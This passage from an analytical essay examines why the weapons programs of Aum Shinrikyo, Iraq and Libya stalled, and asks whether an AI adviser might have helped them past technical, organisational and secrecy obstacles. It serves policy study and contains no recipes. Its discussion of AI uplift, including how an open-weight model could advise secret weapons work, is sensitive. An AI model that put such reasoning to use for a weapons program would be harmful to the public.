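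Members also had reasons to hide bad news. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that leaders exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book describes how harsh punishments for failure led staff to report false results. Even looking unhappy was risky. When Nakagawa became depressed after taking part in the Sakamoto murders, Asahara had him locked for a month in a cell barely big enough to lie down in, with recorded sermons playing day and night.

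Asahara set impossible deadlines and kept starting other projects. Members prospected for uranium in Australia and searched Nikola Tesla's papers in Serbia for a machine that could cause earthquakes. About a dozen people in the inner circle did most of the sensitive work themselves, and some drove the trucks. This kept the work secret, but it cut them off from anyone who could have given a second opinion.

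Aum's fear of the police disrupted its work more than police investigations did. Officers barely investigated the cult even after finding an Aum badge at the Sakamotos' home. When neighbours complained about the smell from the anthrax release in 1993, officers visited and took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The visit still made the cult stop spraying and dismantle the equipment.

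Danzig and colleagues list five technical faults that could explain why the toxin failed, and conclude that some or all of them were to blame. They couldn't narrow the list, even with experienced scientists on the team and years of hindsight. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, thinks the cult most likely never had the right bacteria.

### Why the chemical program got further

Danzig and colleagues accept that Tsuchiya was simply better at his job than Endo, but they think chemistry also suited the cult better for reasons that would apply to other groups:

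- A trained chemist can learn more of the work from books, while biology depends more on tacit knowledge.
- Engineers who understand chemical plants are easier to find than engineers who understand the biological equivalent.
- The cult could buy chemical supplies under cover of ordinary business.
- Chemists can check quickly whether they have made what they intended. Aum's leaders never found out exactly what their biological program had produced.

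The team suggests as a rule of thumb that a maker of ordinary bombs needs days, a chemist weeks, a biologist months and a nuclear terrorist years.

Even so, the cult never managed to make sarin on an industrial scale. About 100 members helped build and run a plant for it. Asahara wanted it quickly, and the rushed construction led to leaks and a serious accident in July 1994. The cult shut the plant down that December. The first edition of the study concluded that the plant made a little sarin, but the second withdrew this and concluded that all the sarin came from laboratory work. Some sources say the plans came from Russia, which the team could not confirm. If so, the cult failed to get the plant working even with professional drawings.

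Tsuchiya's account suggests that a lack of know-how was only part of the problem. In April 1994 he objected to the method his superiors chose for one stage of the work. He thought his own was better, and said that the two men who disagreed with him knew nothing about chemistry. Hideo Murai, the physics graduate in charge of the cult's science, reprimanded him severely, and the cult kept the method he had objected to. Tsuchiya blamed his low rank. He is not a neutral witness, but the second edition also judges that his superiors' method gave a worse product and was harder to scale up.

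The plant resembles the struggling programs that worry some AI analysts more closely than the biological program does. It had a competent specialist, a large budget and a product that already worked on a small scale. Nakagawa believed the cult would have achieved mass production within a few more years.

### Was it the science or the organisation?

Soon after the attack, scholars were asking how such a rich and determined group could have done so badly. Rosenau (2001) put the question in his title, *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program: Why Did It Fail?* The facts were also in doubt. Leitenberg (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons*, argued that much of what people said about the cult's biological work was misinformation that writers had copied from one another. The interviews cleared up some of this, but accounts still differ on basic points such as where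 the bacteria came from.

Writers who worry about AI usually favour a technical explanation. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Jonas Sandbrink argued in 2023 that a lack of technical know-how had held back both Aum and Iraq, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could have helped them overcome some of their difficulties. RAND researchers quoted in Impakter's *How AI Could Help Plan and Execute a Biological Attack* likewise suggest that attacks which once failed for lack of information might succeed with AI, and give Aum's failure to understand its bacteria as an example.

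Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts more weight on organisation. In her view, the management problems that held back the large state programs also held back Aum, and secrecy made them worse. She doesn't deny that the staff lacked skill, but thinks Aum gave them little chance to develop it. Her doubts about AI extend to other new tools. George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, summarises her argument as being that such tools create their own problems, which take new expertise to solve.

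Bleek thinks Aum's bungling contributed about as much to its failure as the inherent difficulty of the work. He calls the failure "over determined", meaning that if the cult had overcome one obstacle, others would have stopped it. This explanation fits the evidence best, but it makes the effect of better advice hard to judge.

Suppose a program has to get past five independent obstacles and has a 50% chance of getting past each. Its overall chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An expert who raises the odds on one obstacle to 90% raises the total to only about 6%. An adviser with broader knowledge who raises all five to 80% raises it to 33%. If one obstacle is a leader who ignores advice, so that only the other four rise to 80%, the total is 20%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a single expert might make little difference to a group like Aum while a broad adviser could make a large one.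 The example also depends on advice improving the odds at every technical stage, which nobody has shown for Aum.

There is also disagreement about how much expertise Aum's staff had. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book classes them as novices, meaning people with a general education in the field but no specific or practical expertise. That description fits Tsuchiya poorly but is reasonable for the biological team, though most definitions of a novice in the AI debate would exclude a graduate researcher in virology. Aum's biological program may therefore never have been capable, which makes it weaker evidence about capable programs that get stuck than its reputation suggests.

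### What could an outside adviser have changed?

The table sorts the causes of failure by whether good technical advice could have affected them. The last column is a judgement made with hindsight, and the interviews cannot confirm it.

| Kind of cause | What happened at Aum | Could advice have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of relevant experience | A virologist ran work on bacteria | Partly, since staff would still have needed practice |
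| Poor feedback | Staff could not agree on what had failed | Yes, if they reported results honestly |
| Staff chosen for loyalty | Rank counted for more than skill | Only by making up for some of the missing skill |
| Secrecy | The inner circle could not consult specialists | Partly, if the adviser could be kept secret too |
| Supply | The cult probably lacked dangerous bacteria | Very little |
| Leaders' interference and haste | Asahara set deadlines and changed priorities | No |
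| Fear of police | Members dismantled equipment and destroyed stocks | Only by shortening the work |

Of the causes of Aum's failure, secrecy is the one where an AI adviser differs most from a human one. Any specialist the cult approached might have gone to the police, but an open-weight model could not have. A commercial chatbot would have been less attractive to the cult, which avoided ordinary suppliers for fear that someone could trace its orders.

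It is harder to judge whether feedback from an adviser would have helped. An adviser could have told members that their results suggested a harmless product, but they already had strong hints of that. The adviser would also have depended on what members chose to report, and some had reasons to lie. The scientists who later interviewed them also had to rely on their accounts and could not identify the fault.

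Advice might have helped the cult most by saving time. Danzig and colleagues see the cult's history as one of persistent trial and error, in which members kept returning to the work and often improved their equipment. The arrests of 1995 ended this work. With fewer failed attempts, the cult might have got further by then. But the accident at the sarin plant came from rushing, and faster progress might only have encouraged Asahara to demand more.

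### Would the cult have asked for advice and believed it?

Some members wanted help. Fumihiro Joyu, a senior leader, tried and failed to recruit a Russian engineer with experience of sarin production to fix the plant's problems. Endo and Tsuchiya both relied heavily on published research. Any of them could plausibly have turned to a chatbot with questions.

Acting on the answers would have been harder. Tsuchiya was already giving his superiors expert advice, and they overruled him. An AI that agreed with him might have strengthened his case, or Murai might have ignored it as well. In the biological program, Endo was best placed to consult an adviser, but he also had the most to lose from hearing that the bacteria were useless. A colleague such as Nakagawa could have asked without telling Endo, but would then have had to challenge a man who outranked him.

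Asahara's approval mattered most in Aum. Joyu recalled that after the group's biological weapons failed, Asahara came to suspect that American officials had exaggerated the danger of such weapons so that groups like his would waste time on them. He might have been equally suspicious of advice from an American chatbot.

The chemists would probably have made better use of an adviser than the biologists, because they had a working product and could check suggestions quickly. How much an adviser would have helped the biological program depends largely on Endo. He never told the interviewers what he thought had gone wrong, and he was among the leaders Japan executed in 2018.

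## Why did Iraq's programs make slow and uneven progress?

Iraq is a much better example of a moderately resourced program than Aum Shinrikyo. It had oil money, scientists trained at foreign universities, and a government that could order ministries and companies to help. Under Saddam Hussein, president from 1979, it worked on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons at the same time, with very different results. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, Iraq had already used chemical weapons for years. It had filled some munitions with biological agents but never used them, and it was still trying to make its first usable batch of enriched uranium for a bomb.

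### One government, three results

The Iraq Survey Group (2004), an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, rated the chemical program a "Full Capability" from 1981 to 1991 and the biological program a "Near-Realization" from 1985 to 1991.

Iraq's army urgently wanted chemical weapons for its war with Iran, which lasted from 1980 to 1988, and it could see on the battlefield whether they worked. Iraq used them against Iranian troops and, in 1988, against Kurdish civilians at Halabja, where it killed thousands of people. The other two programs had neither such urgent demand nor such regular feedback.

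The biological program started with a reasonably strong scientific base. But the regime favoured loyal members of the ruling Ba'ath Party and soon removed the professional scientists, according to the reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book collected by Eden and colleagues. Fear and violence also distorted research decisions, and the need to avoid detection left the program badly organised. Iraq did not admit to making biological weapons until 1995, and an international panel was still examining its account of them in 1997 for UNSCOM, the UN commission in charge of dismantling Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs (UNSCOM, 1997).

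*Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) reports that in the late 1980s one ministry, headed by Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, supervised all these efforts. Bad management at the top therefore can't alone explain why one program succeeded and the others didn't.

The type of weapon probably explains part of the difference. Aum's chemists also got further than its biologists, and most of the reasons Danzig and colleagues gave for this also apply to a state. The comparison between Iraq's own programs is imperfect, since the chemical program was well established before Kamel took over and had the army's full attention. Still, it shows that a frightened and secretive organisation can make terrible weapons when its people and industry are capable of the work.

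### Unclear physics

The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear* chapter records that Saddam was president of Iraq's atomic energy commission from 1973 to 1979 and sponsored its purchase of foreign facilities. But his scientists never fully understood what he wanted from them. When a secretary accidentally typed "Unclear Physics" at the top of a letter, they adopted it as a motto. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used it as the title of her 2016 book on the Iraqi and Libyan programs, and The New York Review of Books retells the story in its review.

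The regime also detained people it needed. It arrested and tortured Hussein Shahristani, one of the program's leaders, on suspicion of straying from party doctrine. When Jafar Dhia Jafar, a physicist who had studied at the University of Birmingham in England, spoke up for him, the regime put Jafar under house arrest.

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor Iraq had bought from France. Saddam promptly released Jafar and put him in charge of a dedicated weapons project. Hymans (2012) writes in *Botching the Bomb* that the raid had stirred the scientists' national pride and that the work went well for a while. Jafar later told inspectors that the enrichment program could not have gone ahead without the attack.

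Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and reached a similar conclusion. She found that the raid triggered a new covert weapons program but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Her study described the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized", as quoted in a USC Dornsife article. Albright dates the program's start earlier, because he thinks Iraq meant to use its imported facilities secretly for weapons from the 1970s. The two accounts are compatible if Saddam had the ambition before 1981 but no organized project to carry it out.

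In January 1982 Iraq set up an office for enrichment, the process that turns natural uranium into bomb material. The office had at most several hundred staff. For its main method, it chose an electromagnetic process that the United States had used in the Second World War and had since largely declassified. The Iraqis thought gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that do the same job, were too difficult at that stage.

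The program began with a great deal of explicit knowledge but still made slow progress. Iraq did not sign the contract for its first electromagnetic production plant until 1987. It was short of more than know-how in those years. It was fighting a long war, and the Iraq Survey Group found that it took serious steps to build a nuclear infrastructure only near the war's end.

The scientists also hid how badly things were going. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes how the leading scientists promised Saddam in 1985 a major breakthrough by 1990, without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline. There was a lot of shouting inside the program and a reorganisation, but nobody would tell Saddam. When they could no longer deny the delays, they blamed another agency, run by Kamel, and Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of them.

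### Kamel, a rival centre and the German engineers

The program split in August 1987, when a research group under Mahdi Obeidi left the atomic energy commission, where Jafar worked, and moved to a separate site that answered directly to Kamel. Inspectors mostly thought that Obeidi and Jafar didn't get on, and that Obeidi's group expected Jafar's electromagnetic method to fail. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear official, said instead that Obeidi had boasted to Kamel about results he could not produce, and then blamed Jafar for not supporting him. Both men, and the people who later described their quarrel, had reasons to shift the blame.

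At the new site, Obeidi's group turned to centrifuges. According to Hymans, Kamel asked Obeidi in 1987 how long the first one would take. Obeidi expected two years but was afraid to say so, and said one year. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed the job, and an expensive part cracked on its first test.

Kamel's patronage had advantages too. He had contacts with German businessmen who were supplying Iraq with conventional arms and missile technology, and they introduced Obeidi's group to German centrifuge specialists. In August 1988 German engineers came to Baghdad with European design data, which the Iraqis immediately copied. More engineers became involved over the next two years. Iraq also signed contracts with several European companies for manufacturing technology and equipment.

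Albright, who interviewed some of the Germans and took part in the inspections, calls their help "key to Iraq's steady progress" with centrifuges. The Iraq Survey Group says the group's progress was slow before the Germans visited. By early 1991 the centre could run one centrifuge on a test stand and was building facilities for a small group of them. Albright estimated that a plant producing useful quantities was still a few years away.

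Those years come close to a natural experiment on whether advice can help a badly run program. Kamel was still in charge and his staff still feared him, yet the work sped up after German specialists arrived. But the specialists also brought documents and access to suppliers, so nobody can say how much their advice alone achieved. The war with Iran also ended in the month of their first visit, which freed money and attention for the nuclear program. An AI adviser might have offered some of the same explanations, but it could not have supplied the equipment.

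### Does political interference explain the delay?

Hymans thinks the main obstacle was political. He argues this at length in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), and his article gives the supporting figures. Seven countries started dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970, and all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Ten more have started since. By 2012, three of those had succeeded, taking about 17 years on average, six had failed, and Iran's program was unresolved.

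The difference is unlikely to be luck. Sixteen of these projects had a clear result, and ten of those succeeded, including all seven early ones. If the ten successes had been spread at random among the sixteen, the chance of that happening would have been about 1%. It is harder to say what caused the change, because the later countries differed from the earlier ones in many ways.

Hymans considers three other explanations. He accepts that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has made weapons programs harder, but its controls became strict only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. Military strikes have a mixed record, and the raid on Osirak seems to have strengthened Saddam's commitment. Hymans thinks leaders who lose interest usually do so because the program is already going badly.

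His own explanation is that nuclear projects need large numbers of skilled people to cooperate, think creatively and care about the result. Managers get this by respecting professional judgement. Most of the later projects were in countries with weak civil services, where rulers relied on greed and fear and interfered in technical decisions. Their staff learned to avoid attention and blame others. A review from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) describes China as the book's counterexample. Mao Zedong pushed hard for a bomb, but an able manager, Nie Rongzhen, was free to run the work, and China tested a device after about five years.

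Few leaders were more frightening than Stalin, yet his program succeeded. Hymans explains this by arguing that Soviet physicists kept much of their autonomy inside the police state. The New York Review of Books repeats a story, which may be apocryphal, that the head of the secret police complained to Stalin about the physicists' politics. Stalin supposedly told him to leave them alone and said they could be shot later.

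Anecdotes from Iraq fit Hymans's argument well. Besides setting the 45-day deadline, Kamel made competing teams duplicate each other's work and demanded technical changes that made earlier work nearly useless. The scientists' promises to Saddam and their attempts to blame someone else are also what Hymans would expect.

The timing fits Hymans's argument less well. He says that the program advanced after 1981 and that Kamel wrecked it from the mid-1980s. In the other accounts, the program produced little before Kamel. The Iraq Survey Group dates Kamel's first nuclear study to April 1987 and his control of the whole program to late 1988, when centrifuge work and plant construction sped up. Hymans could reply that Iraq bought this progress abroad and that a better manager would have got more for the money. That may well be true, but it means that Kamel's interference slowed the program without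 stopping it, and that he both helped and harmed it.

Braut-Hegghammer also blames Saddam, but for different reasons. In a talk summarised by VCDNP (2017), a research centre in Vienna, she argued that neither Iraq nor Libya made the bomb its top priority, and that both leaders had weakened the institutions they needed. She thinks a dictator who rules through personal loyalty can still get a bomb if the state beneath him works well enough. Iraq's state worked better than Libya's, which would explain why Iraq got much closer to a bomb. Hymans treats a leader's flagging interest as a result of failure, while Braut-Hegghammer treats low priority as a cause of it. In Iraq it could have been both, since poor results gave Saddam little reason to put the bomb ahead of a war he was already fighting.

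Hymans's argument may explain Iraq's biological program better than its nuclear one. In his review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, he suggested that the Soviet biological program was so large and fragmented that its scientists could avoid some of Moscow's interference, while the staff of Iraq's smaller program could not avoid interference from Saddam's inner circle. He offered this as a hypothesis, and testing it would require better comparisons between programs.

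### How close was Iraq to a bomb?

Iraq told inspectors that it formally decided to build nuclear weapons in 1988 and planned to have the first by the summer of 1991. It had no chance of meeting that date with its own uranium. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its main electromagnetic plant was at least a year behind schedule, and Albright judged that the plant would not have produced enough uranium for one bomb before 1992.

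The invasion of Kuwait led to a "crash program" to make a single weapon within six months from research-reactor fuel that Iraq had promised to use peacefully. When the bombing began in mid-January 1991, the program was several months behind schedule. Inspectors thought Iraq might have finished a device in the second half of 1991 if it had solved certain technical problems. The Iraq Survey Group lists deficiencies at several stages, so solving one problem would not have been enough.

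Even so, the long-term effort was speeding up. The nuclear staff had grown from several hundred in 1982 to several thousand by early 1991. Iraq was starting up equipment at the electromagnetic plant and had produced its first tiny amounts of enriched uranium. It had also begun building a complex for weapons research and production in August 1988. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* estimates that Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Braut-Hegghammer also thinks Iraq could have succeeded during the 1990s, and describes it as on the threshold of a nuclear capability despite "gross inefficiencies".

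Hymans calls this a myth. He thinks the program had crumbled from within by 1991, and that its staff were exhausted, cynical and divided. He accepts that Iraq had enough equipment to build a bomb within a couple of years, but thinks it would also have needed a motivated, professional team. Robert Kelley, a former international inspector, called the program a "spectacular failure" and one of the most expensive efforts in history for the amount of material it produced.

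Cost per gram is a poor measure of how close a program is to success, because most of the spending comes before the first useful output. Iraq's machines were only starting to work when the war stopped them. The evidence of faster progress is stronger than the evidence of collapse, though it can't show that Iraq would have overcome the remaining problems.

Estimates of the program's size vary widely. In September 1991, a report reproduced in the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* put the workforce at 10,000 or more and the cost in billions of dollars. The next month, the inspector David Kay told the US Senate that the nuclear effort had involved about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* quotes his testimony and mentions a cost of $5 billion, which later estimates doubled. Albright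 puts the cost of the enrichment program at more than $1 billion, and Hymans uses $1 billion for ten years of work.

Some of these figures probably measure different things. Builders and support workers may account for much of the gap in staff numbers, and the value of all the buildings would exceed the cost of the enrichment research. Albright thought only a few hundred people were essential. That number is a better guide to Iraq's know-how than the total, and it suggests that jailing, frightening or setting against each other even a small number of people could have hurt the program.

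### Bombs and inspectors

Iraq had kept most of the program secret from outsiders. Not long before its exposure, a senior official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had praised the country's compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty as "exemplary". Secrecy had ruined Aum's work, but a state could evidently manage it better because it could build whole factories under false names and keep police and neighbours away.

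Sources disagree about how much the 1991 bombing damaged Iraq's nuclear program. Hymans writes that American bombs mostly missed the nuclear sites. The Iraq Survey Group says the attackers hit nearly all the key facilities and largely destroyed the electromagnetic plants, but never found the centrifuge research centre. Its account is more detailed. Both sources agree that some important work survived.

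Inspectors did more lasting damage. Iraq left most of the program out of its April 1991 declaration, and the next month Kamel ordered his staff to collect the incriminating documents and equipment, which they then hid. Iraq admitted to the large enrichment effort only after inspectors seized parts of it that summer. In September and October, the IAEA recovered many documents. According to an official account reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq took most of them back by force, kept them for about six hours, and removed some before returning the rest.

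Iraq disclosed more after Kamel defected to Jordan in August 1995, handing over more than half a million pages, but it continued to dispute details. According to a United Nations (1997) record, Iraq at first denied that its intelligence service had any role in the nuclear program, although inspectors had several hundred pages about it.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991 and that there had been no concerted effort to restart it. It judged more broadly that Iraq's capability in weapons of mass destruction was "essentially destroyed in 1991", although Saddam hoped to rebuild it once UN sanctions ended.

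Saddam's regime tried to preserve its nuclear know-how by keeping scientists together, giving them related work, stopping them from leaving the country and later raising their pay. Some scientists hid documents and equipment at home or elsewhere. The Survey Group still found that Iraq's ability to restart the program declined each year. This supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's view that weapons skills fade without practice, even when the people and papers survive, although the decline was not only a loss of skill, because Iraq had also lost its plants.

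Many outsiders misjudged Iraq's progress. In 1993 the CIA believed that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians. In his 2002 revision, Albright expressed deep concern that Iraq was making steady progress towards a weapon. These fears were reasonable given how much Iraq had hidden before, but they were wrong. Outsiders could not tell from the number of experts and documents whether anyone was using them.

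### Would better advice have met the binding constraint?

The reasons changed over time. Before 1981 Iraq's nuclear scientists lacked a clear goal and risked arrest, and no technical adviser could have changed that. Between 1982 and 1987 they had a goal but struggled to make enrichment work. Better advice would probably have helped them then, since the centrifuge effort sped up when it got some. From 1988 the difficulties were increasingly in manufacturing, construction and getting large plants to run. Advice could still have saved time, but Iraq also needed equipment and working plants.

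A few months could have mattered most in the crash program, which had to solve several technical problems at once, under a deadline and with a war approaching. A capable AI might have helped with some of them. But the staff would still have had to do the physical work, which inspectors estimated would have continued until well after the bombing began.

Obeidi's conversation with Kamel failed for a different reason. Obeidi had a realistic estimate but was too frightened to give it. An AI model would not have helped him there, since he already knew the answer. It might have been more useful to Kamel, who had no technical training and could not understand the reports he received. If a model had explained them, he might have set more sensible deadlines. He might equally have used it to catch scientists who exaggerated, and so made everyone more afraid.

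Iraq also turned down some outside help. A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who later sold centrifuge technology to Libya, tried to sell his package to Iraq, but the Iraqis didn't trust him and refused.

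## Did outside experts rescue struggling programs in Libya and elsewhere?

Libya also turned down Khan's first offer. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), he met a senior Libyan official in January 1984, explained what a country needs to make nuclear material, and offered to sell centrifuge technology. The official thought Libya didn't have the people for it. Libya later changed its mind and spent years buying from Khan's network, but it had never enriched any uranium by the time it gave up its program in December 2003.

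Outside experts and suppliers offered programs know-how that the programs could not produce themselves, so their record is the closest historical test of AI troubleshooting, though a rough one. Human advisers often brought equipment, contacts and hands-on help as well as advice, so a program that did badly with them would probably have done no better with advice alone. But an AI adviser has some advantages that no human visitor had, and these could matter if the visitors failed because they lacked time or trust.

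### Thirty years of buying

In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer writes that Libya had pursued nuclear weapons since 1970, soon after Muammar Gaddafi took power. Libya told the IAEA that its program did not aim at weapons until the mid-1980s. Her date is probably more accurate, since the Libyan government had a reason to present its early work as peaceful.

The Soviet Union built Libya a research centre with a small reactor, which started up in 1981. Between 1978 and 1981, Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger. In 1986 it bought a modular uranium-processing plant from a Japanese company. Libyan staff assembled part of the plant but never ran it.

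Around the same time, an intermediary supplied two boxes of microfiches with designs for four more nuclear facilities. Inspectors later traced some of the engineers who had drawn the designs. The engineers had known that the work was secret and that the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but not who the customer was. The drawings were very detailed but left out the most sensitive parts, and the numbering suggested that some boxes were missing. Libya never chose sites for the buildings.

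The closest parallel to an AI adviser is a foreign expert who helped Libyan technicians try to develop a centrifuge from the early 1980s until 1992. They did not produce one that worked in that time. Very little documentation of the work survives, and the IAEA could conclude only that Libya's account was "not inconsistent" with its findings, a phrase it uses when it has too little information to confirm what a state has told it. It is unclear whether the technicians were unable to use good advice or the expert lacked the skill to help them.

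Libya went back to Khan between 1989 and 1991 and bought drawings and some components for his basic centrifuge. It set up a committee of scientists to evaluate them, and officials decided the information was not worth what they had paid. United Nations sanctions then hindered the program, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai.

In 1995 Libya revived the program and contacted the network again. Two years later it received 20 assembled centrifuges and components for another 200. Libya did not complete a successful test of a single machine until October 2000. By then the network had also delivered two centrifuges of a more advanced type. Although Libya had barely learned to run one basic machine, it was planning an industrial plant and ordered 5,000 of the advanced centrifuges, later raising the order to 10,000.

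### What Libya had when it stopped

Libya had begun to install three groups of basic centrifuges, the largest meant to hold 64 machines. None was complete when Libya decided in April 2002 to move the equipment for security reasons. Parts for the advanced type arrived in large quantities from December 2002, but they included no rotating parts, so Libya could not have assembled a complete machine from them. The Arms Control Association quotes an American official's three possible explanations for the missing components: Khan's suppliers had cheated Libya, the goods had gone back to the sender, or somebody else had them.

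The network had also given Libya documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. Libya said it had done no work on them. Inspectors visited research institutes, universities and military workshops, found no sign of such work, and concluded that Libya was not capable of designing or making the components. Libya therefore had instructions for the last stage of a bomb program while still stuck at an early one.

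Gaddafi gave up the program mostly for political reasons. Officials who wanted to end Libya's isolation persuaded him that the oil industry would recover once sanctions ended, and that the United States and Britain would offer further support. Libya had offered in the 1990s to discuss the program, and the talks that ended it began before the invasion of Iraq.

It is less clear whether the leaders knew how badly the program was going. Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the program's last director both told Braut-Hegghammer that it had been five years from the nuclear threshold, an estimate she calls clearly unrealistic. Other officials told her there had not been much of a program to give up. Each group had an interest in its version, since a nearly finished program made Libya's concession look larger and a negligible one made the deal look better.

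### Why nobody could use the equipment

The drawings and machines came from abroad, but Libya needed its own workforce to use them. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, blames Libya's failure on the weakness of its state. Gaddafi had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s, during what he called a Cultural Revolution. The country could not educate enough scientists and engineers, so it hired foreigners, including many Egyptians. Some Egyptians went on strike during a conflict between Libya and Egypt in 1977, and apparently got better conditions.

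Libyan scientists often didn't turn up for work, and the regime could hardly dismiss them when it had so few. Some laboratory equipment broke and nobody knew how to repair it. Staff left other equipment unopened because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would damage it. Telephones and photocopiers didn't work, and sand clogged the pipes of the Soviet reactor.

Libya had the money and the handful of officials needed to buy equipment and drawings, but using them required technicians who could maintain a machine, engineers who could adapt a drawing to the local workshop, and managers who would notice when this wasn't happening. The suppliers had acquired these abilities while developing the technology, and Libya could not buy them along with it. The government also kept changing which body ran the program, and later blamed these changes for the loss of its records. The changes probably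 also broke up whatever teams had formed and dispersed their shared tacit knowledge.

Braut-Hegghammer also mentions allegations that officials made money from the black-market deals. If true, this would help explain why Libya kept ordering equipment it could not run, since those officials would have profited whether or not anyone used it. The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* concludes more generally that ordinary practical details decide whether a nuclear weapons program succeeds.

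The official who met Khan in 1984 was right that Libya's main constraint was a shortage of people, and nothing Khan later sold made up for it.

Outside help did achieve something in Libya. Libyan technicians had no working centrifuge after about a decade with an adviser, but they got one running about three years after ready-made machines arrived. This suggests that finished equipment makes up for missing skill better than advice does, but the evidence is weak because the technicians may also have improved in the meantime.

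### Help that worked at Stepnogorsk

The Soviet Union's transfer of anthrax production to Stepnogorsk is a better example of successful help because the visiting scientists closed the gaps in the factory staff's knowledge.

Even so, the transfer was slow, taking between five and eight years. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports five years of production and three of adaptation, but it is unclear whether the adaptation happened during those five years or after them. The finished weapon also differed from the institute's design. The factory's staff had to do some development of their own, so the visitors could not simply have told them the answer. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that the Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its original designers on site.

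An AI adviser might have closed some of the knowledge gaps behind the delay sooner, at least where the missing knowledge could be put into words. The years of adaptation consisted largely of experiments. Nobody has published how many were dead ends, so there is no way to estimate how many of them good advice would have prevented.

Another comparison roughly indicates how much time experienced teachers save. The Soviet virologists of the 1970s, who had such teachers, needed about five years to learn weapons work. In the Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that American scientists, who had nobody to learn from, told her they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough.

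Teachers may not have saved the fifteen years that the comparison suggests, because the Americans started some thirty years earlier, when biologists understood much less, and because feeling that one knows enough is a vague measure. In her reply to the reviews collected by Eden and colleagues, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that by the 1960s the Soviet program had achieved about as much as the American one, despite the Soviets' 20-year head start. A program can evidently gain a lot of experience and then waste much of it through bad organisation.

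Her book treats foreign help as useful only if the recipient can absorb it, which depends on its existing skills and organisation. This fits both cases, since Stepnogorsk could absorb help and Libya mostly couldn't. It may also explain why foreign specialists seem to have speeded up centrifuge work in Iraq, where the state worked better than Libya's. The argument becomes circular if the only evidence that a program could absorb help is that the help worked. For Libya, at least, there is other evidence, because years before the main purchases failed, its officials said they lacked the people they needed.

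### Can help hold a program back?

Some scholars think outside help is one of the main reasons nuclear weapons spread. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) used data on transfers of sensitive nuclear materials and technology, and found that states that receive such help, or have strong capabilities of their own, are more likely to produce nuclear weapons. He argues that recipients can skip stages of design and learn from more experienced scientists.

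Montgomery was more sceptical in *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005). He reviewed the technical progress of Iran, North Korea and Libya, all customers of Pakistani suppliers, and found that none had significantly shortened its development time. He thought they lacked tacit knowledge. Despite its slow progress, North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kroenig asks which states end up with nuclear weapons and Montgomery asks how fast states that receive help acquire them. Help could make success more likely without making it much quicker. Suppliers may also prefer customers who already look likely to succeed, which would make their help seem more effective than it was.

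Montgomery later went further, arguing in a 2013 essay, "Stop Helping Me", that assistance can impede a nuclear program. He and Hymans both cite the essay in their reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book. In one episode Montgomery takes from it, the United States knew in the late 1970s that the Shah's Iran was studying lasers as a way to enrich uranium, but let it import some anyway because American officials had concluded that the method would not work. Montgomery wondered whether governments should likewise let others waste their efforts on biological weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that this had failed badly in the past, because what is unachievable in one setting may be achievable in another.

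The Libyan record suggests several ways outside help might do harm. Libya moved from the foreign expert's centrifuge to Khan's basic model and then to his advanced one, without mastering any of them. Each change made some of the staff's experience less useful, much as Aum's switch from botulinum toxin to anthrax did. Companies or individuals in 13 countries also made and shipped the network's goods. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that a secret program that buys from many sources may get parts that don't fit together or suit its needs, and then has to do more research to make them work. A program that buys finished machines also learns less than one that makes its own.

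But nothing suggests that Libya would have done better without Khan's help. The evidence that his help wasted Libya's money is clearer than the evidence that it slowed the program down. The argument that outside help does harm is more convincing for a competent team that gives up its own workable approach because an impressive outsider recommends another.

AI could do the same sort of harm. A model that always generates another suggestion may tempt a team to keep changing direction, especially if its leaders are impatient. Montgomery has since written about AI directly in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, which groups it with 3D printing and remote sensing and argues that such technologies do not independently help or hinder proliferation.

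His earlier policy advice may be less secure. Because the recipients lacked tacit knowledge, he thought the best way to stop them was to target the few suppliers who had it, above all Pakistan. That works only while few people have the know-how. If AI models could provide much of it, closing down a network like Khan's would achieve less. It is disputed whether they can, and they could not supply the machines that such networks also provided.

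### Did most countries need help at all?

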